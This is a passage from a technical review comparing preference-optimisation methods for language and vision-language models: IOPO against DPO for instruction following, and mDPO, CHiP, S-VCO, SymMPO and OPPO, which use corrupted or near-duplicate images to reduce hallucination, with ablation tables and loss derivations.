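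A fairer control is to train DPO on IOPO's own data, with y1 preferred to y2 under x1 and y2 preferred to y1 under x2. This uses the same four combinations and the same number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues report that the extra tokens helped DPO on some tests and hurt it on others, and that IOPO remained ahead. IOPO also outperformed SFT trained on both matching combinations. They conclude that IOPO's advantage comes mainly from modelling both kinds of preference.

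Training with IOPO needs about four times as much memory as SFT and twice as much as DPO at the same batch size. It took 34.3 hours, compared with 26.3 for DPO and 14.5 for SFT. The trained models all run at the same speed.

### Rows or columns alone

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on only one kind of contrast, using the same four combinations. The response-only version compares the stories along each row, and appears to be the same as the control that trains DPO on IOPO's data. The instruction-only version compares the entries down each column and leaves out the difference in log Z. These are the averages of the eight scores in the study:

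| Method | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with deliberately worse responses | 63.9 | 69.5 |
| Response contrast only, IOPO data | 65.2 | 70.6 |
| Instruction contrast only, IOPO data | 64.6 | 70.7 |
| IOPO | 66.7 | 72.0 |

The two kinds of contrast did almost equally well. Response contrast was 0.6 points ahead with Qwen, and instruction contrast was 0.1 points ahead with Llama. The study gives one score per configuration, so such small differences could be due to chance.

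This is the closest substitute for a comparison the Suri experiments lack, between corrupted instructions and rejected responses. It suggests that a model can learn about as much from contrasting instructions as from contrasting responses, even without the log Z term. It does not test the form of the idea that needs the least data, since the instruction-only version still used two responses, each under both instructions. It also used a DPO loss with a reference model instead of I-ORPO's loss.

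Using both columns may have reduced the harm from omitting log Z. For y1, x1 is the right instruction, so the missing term is β × [log Z(x1) − log Z(x2)]. For y2, x2 is the right instruction, so the missing term has the same size and the opposite sign. The two terms cancel when the margins are added. I-ORPO's data has only one response per pair of instructions, so the terms would not cancel this way if a developer trained on it with a DPO loss.

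Nearly half of IOPO's lead over DPO in average score came from the data. Replacing the deliberately bad responses accounts for 1.3 of the 2.8 points for Qwen and 1.1 of the 2.5 for Llama. On Llama's strict IFEval score, the new data alone raised DPO from 71.5 to 77.9, and IOPO's loss added only 0.3 more.

IOPO and the response-only version use the same four combinations and push them in the same directions, so the remaining lead needs another explanation. The combined comparison may tolerate flaws in the data. Adding or removing a constraint can make only one of the mismatched combinations bad, because a response that satisfies the longer list of constraints also satisfies the shorter one, whereas revising a constraint can make both bad.

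Suppose that a response has a reward of 3 if it satisfies the instruction and 1 if it does not, and that y1 and y2 differ on the changed constraint. The true margins are then:

| Change from x1 to x2 | Row x1 | Row x2 | Column y1 | Column y2 | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint added | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Constraint removed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Constraint revised | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

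When a constraint is added or removed, one row and one column contain a tie that is labeled as a clear preference. The combined margin is positive in every case, so IOPO's label is always right. Zhang and colleagues chose the three kinds of change equally often, so such ties could affect up to two thirds of the examples, though the final check may have removed some. They did not test the three kinds separately. If this explanation is correct, IOPO's lead should shrink when every change contradicts a constraint.

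A cheaper version of IOPO drops one of the four combinations, x2 with y2:

cheaper margin = β × [ 2 × L(x1, y1) − L(x1, y2) − L(x2, y1) ]

This version needs about 1.5 times as much memory as DPO instead of twice as much. The terms for Z no longer cancel, since x1 has a net weight of 1 and x2 a net weight of −1. Even so, it scored 0.48 points below full IOPO on average and 2.03 above DPO. The uncancelled terms seem to reduce performance little when the instructions differ in a few constraints.

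Developers can also get both rows without IOPO's loss. In reverse preference optimisation, Huang and colleagues edit the instruction into two versions, one to fit each response. Each response is then chosen under its own version and rejected under the other.

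## Corrupted images as negative inputs

Some language models accept an image along with an instruction, so a developer can corrupt the image and leave the instruction unchanged. Researchers do this mainly to reduce hallucination, in which a model describes things that are not in the image. Models hallucinate partly because they rely on the instruction and make little use of the image.

### Training without the pictures

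In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested how much DPO learns from images by removing them from the training data. They trained one copy of Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 preference pairs and another on the same pairs without the images. Each full pair had an image, a question, a better answer and a worse one. They tested the models on MMHal-Bench, which has 96 questions about pictures and uses GPT-4 to score each answer from 0 to 6. Ordinary DPO raised Bunny's score from 2.11 to 2.28. Training without images did about as well, or slightly better.

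DPO can learn any consistent difference between the two answers. For example, if the better answers tend to be more detailed, the model can learn to write more detail without using the picture. DPO's score did not keep improving as the team added preference pairs, so more data did not solve the problem.

This result comes from one small model and a short test, and two models can reach the same score by learning different things. Other measurements point the same way, though. *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability a model assigned to each of 1,000 captions with the matching image, with an image that contradicted the caption, and with no image. On average, the captions were most probable with no image and least probable with the matching one.

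Newer and larger models also answer many questions correctly without the picture. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and found that four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Some of that accuracy comes from guessing. For example, a model that answers 60% of four-option questions correctly with images and 45% without them keeps 75% of its accuracy, but random guessing alone would get 25% of the questions right. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 61% of multiple-choice questions, whereas at least one of five random guessers would have been right on 70%. On open-ended questions, where guessing rarely works, at least one of the five models was right on 17.5%.

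### The mDPO loss

Wang and colleagues added two terms to DPO. The first compares the same answer under two images, the original m_w and a damaged version m_l. The second, the anchor, rewards the model for keeping the chosen answer at least as probable as it was before training. With r̂ for the implicit reward,

mDPO loss = DPO loss − log σ( r̂(m_w, x, y_w) − r̂(m_l, x, y_w) ) − log σ( r̂(m_w, x, y_w) − δ )

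The team set δ to 0 and made the corrupted image by taking a random crop of less than 20% of the original. The image term has the same form as an instruction contrast, with the image in place of the instruction, and both omit the difference in log Z.

Suppose the picture shows a lighthouse keeper with a lantern, the chosen response describes it correctly, and the rejected one adds a dog that is not there. The table shows three possible results of training, with β at 0.1:

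| | Before training | Model uses the image | Model learns only from the text | Chosen response falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in chosen response, true image | 0 | +2 | +2 | −4 |
| Change in rejected response, true image | 0 | −4 | −4 | −10 |
| Change in chosen response, damaged image | 0 | −3 | +2 | −9 |
| DPO term | 0.693 | 0.437 | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| Image term | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.693 | 0.474 |
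| Anchor term | 0.693 | 0.598 | 0.598 | 0.913 |
| mDPO loss | 2.079 | 1.509 | 1.728 | 1.824 |

DPO alone gives all three results the same loss. The image term gives the first and second different losses, and the anchor penalises the third, which is a case of likelihood displacement. The anchor discourages displacement but does not prevent it, because the loss in the last column is still lower than before training.

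### How much the image comparison adds

The team trained Bunny with each new term separately and with both. As well as MMHal-Bench, they used Object HalBench, which measures how many of a model's image descriptions mention an object that is not in the picture:

| Training | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
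| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO with anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO with image comparison | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| mDPO (both) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

The image comparison helps more than the anchor does, and the two together raise the MMHal-Bench score by more than twice the sum of their separate gains. This may be because the anchor limits likelihood displacement, which the image comparison alone allows.

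About half of mDPO's lead over DPO on MMHal-Bench comes from one of the benchmark's eight categories, questions that assume something false about the picture. Bunny scored 1.50 on these after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. The gain fits the method's purpose, because answering these questions requires checking the words against the image, but it makes the overall improvement look broader than it is. Bunny also mentioned fewer objects after mDPO, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong. On AMBER, another hallucination test, its descriptions covered 67.4% of the objects in the pictures after mDPO, compared with 74.1% after DPO.

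Later comparisons are less favourable. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B with DPO and with mDPO on the same 21,400 examples. The mDPO model scored higher on MMHal-Bench (2.71, compared with 2.44 for DPO) and answered AMBER's questions more accurately (80.6%, compared with 71.3%), but it hallucinated in 19.9% of its Object HalBench descriptions, compared with 12.9% for the DPO model. A 13-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. They suspect that the captions they used to build the pairs lacked fine detail, but DPO learned from the same pairs, so this does not explain why adding an image comparison made the Object HalBench result worse.

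*Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (Zou, Deng et al., 2026) tested a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Its MMHal-Bench score was 3.29 before training, 3.31 after DPO and 3.30 after mDPO. The large gains on Bunny may therefore depend on starting with a weak model.

### Ways to damage an image

The choice of damaged image matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues compared several kinds on Bunny. Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, did the same on LLaVA-1.6, using a method that combines the image comparison with extra comparisons of parts of the responses. These are the hallucination rates on Object HalBench:

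| Damaged image | Bunny, mDPO | LLaVA-1.6, CHiP |
|---|---|---|
| No image comparison | 40.3% | 9.2% |
| Another image chosen at random | 40.7% | 10.9% |
| Black image | – | 9.4% |
| Rotated image | – | 7.8% |
| Crop of 20% to 50% | 33.7% | – |
| Mild alterations that keep the content | 32.3% | – |
| Crop (under 20% for Bunny) | 27.0% | 5.8% |
| Random noise | – | 4.9% |

On this test, comparing the true image with a black or unrelated one was no better than leaving out the comparison. On MMHal-Bench, unrelated images did raise Bunny's score from 2.36 to 2.81, but cropped images raised it further. The result resembles the one for unrelated instructions, which are also too easy to tell apart from the original.

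Training with a black image can teach a model to make an answer less probable when there is nothing to see, and training with an unrelated image can teach it to check the general subject, but neither requires it to notice details such as whether the keeper is holding a lantern. Noise removes detail gradually, so the amount matters. Fu and colleagues got the best results with 500 small steps of noise. They suggest that fewer steps leave the two images too similar for the label to be clear, while more steps make the damage too obvious.

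Cropping is less predictable because its effect depends on which part of the picture remains. If the crop still shows the keeper and the lantern, the description may still be correct, in which case the crop is not a valid corruption. This may be why results for cropping vary. Liu and colleagues found that crops with half the original width and height did worse than noisy images, similar photographs or images generated from a caption.

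Noise and cropping also leave visible traces. Wu and colleagues object that a model can learn to reject any image that looks damaged without checking whether it matches the answer, much as a model could learn to recognise edited instructions.

Damaged images can also be used to produce rejected responses, which corresponds to answering a corrupted instruction. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), two earlier methods, POVID and BPO, did this with blurred images, which elicited hallucinated answers.

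### Near-duplicate images

To avoid the shortcut, Wu and colleagues used pairs of realistic images that differ in one respect: an object, an attribute such as colour, the number of objects or their positions. Most of the altered images came from image-editing software. The team used two image-recognition models to select pairs with similar overall content but different visual detail. GPT-4o then turned the captions into a question with a different answer for each image. The dataset has about 11,000 pairs.

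Their method, symmetrical visual contrastive optimisation (S-VCO), uses a prompt with no image as a midpoint. Write L(y | m) for the log ratio of the trained model's probability of an answer to the reference model's, given image m and the question. For an answer y1 that matches image m1 and contradicts m2, the loss is

one-sided loss = −log σ( β1 × [ L(y1 | m1) − L(y1 | no image) ] ) − log σ( β2 × [ L(y1 | no image) − L(y1 | m2) ] )

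The first term makes the answer more probable with the right image than with no image, and the second makes it less probable with the wrong image than with no image. S-VCO adds the same two terms for y2, with the images swapped. As with instructions used in both directions, this stops the model from reducing the loss by rejecting edited images in general.

The team compared the methods on LLaVA-Next-Interleave 7B. VLFeedback is an ordinary preference dataset, and the last column averages the relative improvement over nine measures:

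| Method | Training data | MMHal-Bench score | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.74 | – |
| DPO | VLFeedback | 2.70 | −0.1% |
| mDPO | VLFeedback | 2.97 | +1.9% |
| SFT | Near-duplicates | 2.68 | −2.0% |
| DPO | Near-duplicates | 2.92 | +4.7% |
| mDPO | Near-duplicates | 3.04 | +4.7% |
| One-sided loss | Near-duplicates | 3.16 | +6.0% |
| S-VCO | Near-duplicates | 3.28 | +8.6% |

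More than half of S-VCO's 8.6% average gain comes from two measures on MMHal-Bench, which has 96 questions, so the average gain on the other measures is smaller. DPO went from no improvement to 4.7% when the team changed only the training set, so the data account for much of S-VCO's gain. SFT on the matching images and answers made the model slightly worse, so good examples were not enough without a comparison. The one-sided version also did worse than the symmetrical one, though it had half as many comparisons to learn from.

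Liu and colleagues built SymMPO, a symmetrical method that compares responses. They pair each photograph with the most similar one in the dataset and write an answer to the same question for both. Each answer is the chosen response for its own image and the rejected response for the other, as when a developer uses both rows of the lighthouse table, and Z(x) cancels. With LLaVA-1.5 7B, SymMPO scored 2.89 on MMHal-Bench with a hallucination rate of 42.7%, compared with 2.71 and 50.0% for mDPO. On Object HalBench, it was barely better than mDPO and well behind DPO.

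Zou and colleagues rank three versions of an image instead of two. Their method, OPPO, enlarges the region the model already attends to most, and trains the model to give a correct answer the highest probability with the enlarged version, a lower probability with the original and the lowest with a noisy version. When they removed this ranking from the loss, LLaVA-NeXT's hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose from 4.3% to 9.0%. The improvements on Qwen2.5-VL were small, with an MMHal-Bench score of 3.38 compared with 3.31 for DPO. All the methods they tested also reduced accuracy on KIE-HVQA, a test of reading text in images, from 43.5% to 31.6% after OPPO, 29.0% after DPO and 27.8% after mDPO. Zou and colleagues suggest that training weakened the model's ability to follow that test's long instructions.

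### From images to written instructions

Wang and colleagues suggest that DPO may neglect part of the input whenever a prompt has several components. A long list of constraints is such a prompt, and their control experiment is easy to adapt to it. The adapted experiment would remove one constraint from every training instruction, run DPO on the same pairs of responses, and test whether the model learns to follow that constraint less well. If the model follows it just as well, the pairs were not teaching it to use the constraint in the instruction.

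However, models do not always neglect the same input. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews evidence that question-answering models tend to ignore the image, while robot-control models tend to ignore the instruction. Chat models start from a better position than the image model that gave captions the lowest probability when shown the right picture. In the Suri tests, the original Mistral model already favoured the correct instruction in most cases, though less reliably when the instruction had only one constraint. Instruction contrasts may therefore have less neglect to correct, except when the instruction has only one constraint.

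The main difference is that damaging an image usually removes information, whereas corrupting an instruction asks for something else. A black picture is closer to a dropped constraint than to a contradicted one. If half of all lighthouse keepers in photographs held lanterns, "a lantern" would still be a reasonable guess without the picture. Making that answer much less probable does not teach the model what to write instead. The best response may be to say that the picture is missing, but mDPO's loss does not include that response. Asadi and colleagues show that this matters in practice. When no image was supplied, the models they tested confidently described one more than 60% of the time.

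A corrupted instruction has a correct response of its own, so a developer can write one and use the pair in both directions. This does not work with black images, the only kind with which SymMPO did worse than mDPO. Liu and colleagues attribute that result to the lack of anything meaningful to say about a black image. The true counterpart of changing "first-person" to "third-person" is a near-duplicate image in which the keeper holds a telescope instead of a lantern. Such images are harder to make than edited sentences, and the edit may not produce the intended change, so Wu and colleagues had to filter theirs.

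Their one-sided loss is the closest image counterpart to I-ORPO, because it uses a single answer and contrasts only the inputs. It improved the model by 6.0% on average, more than DPO did with two answers to the same images. This is encouraging for replacing a rejected response with a corrupted input, but the loss also uses a reference model and a prompt with no image, and I-ORPO has no equivalent of either.
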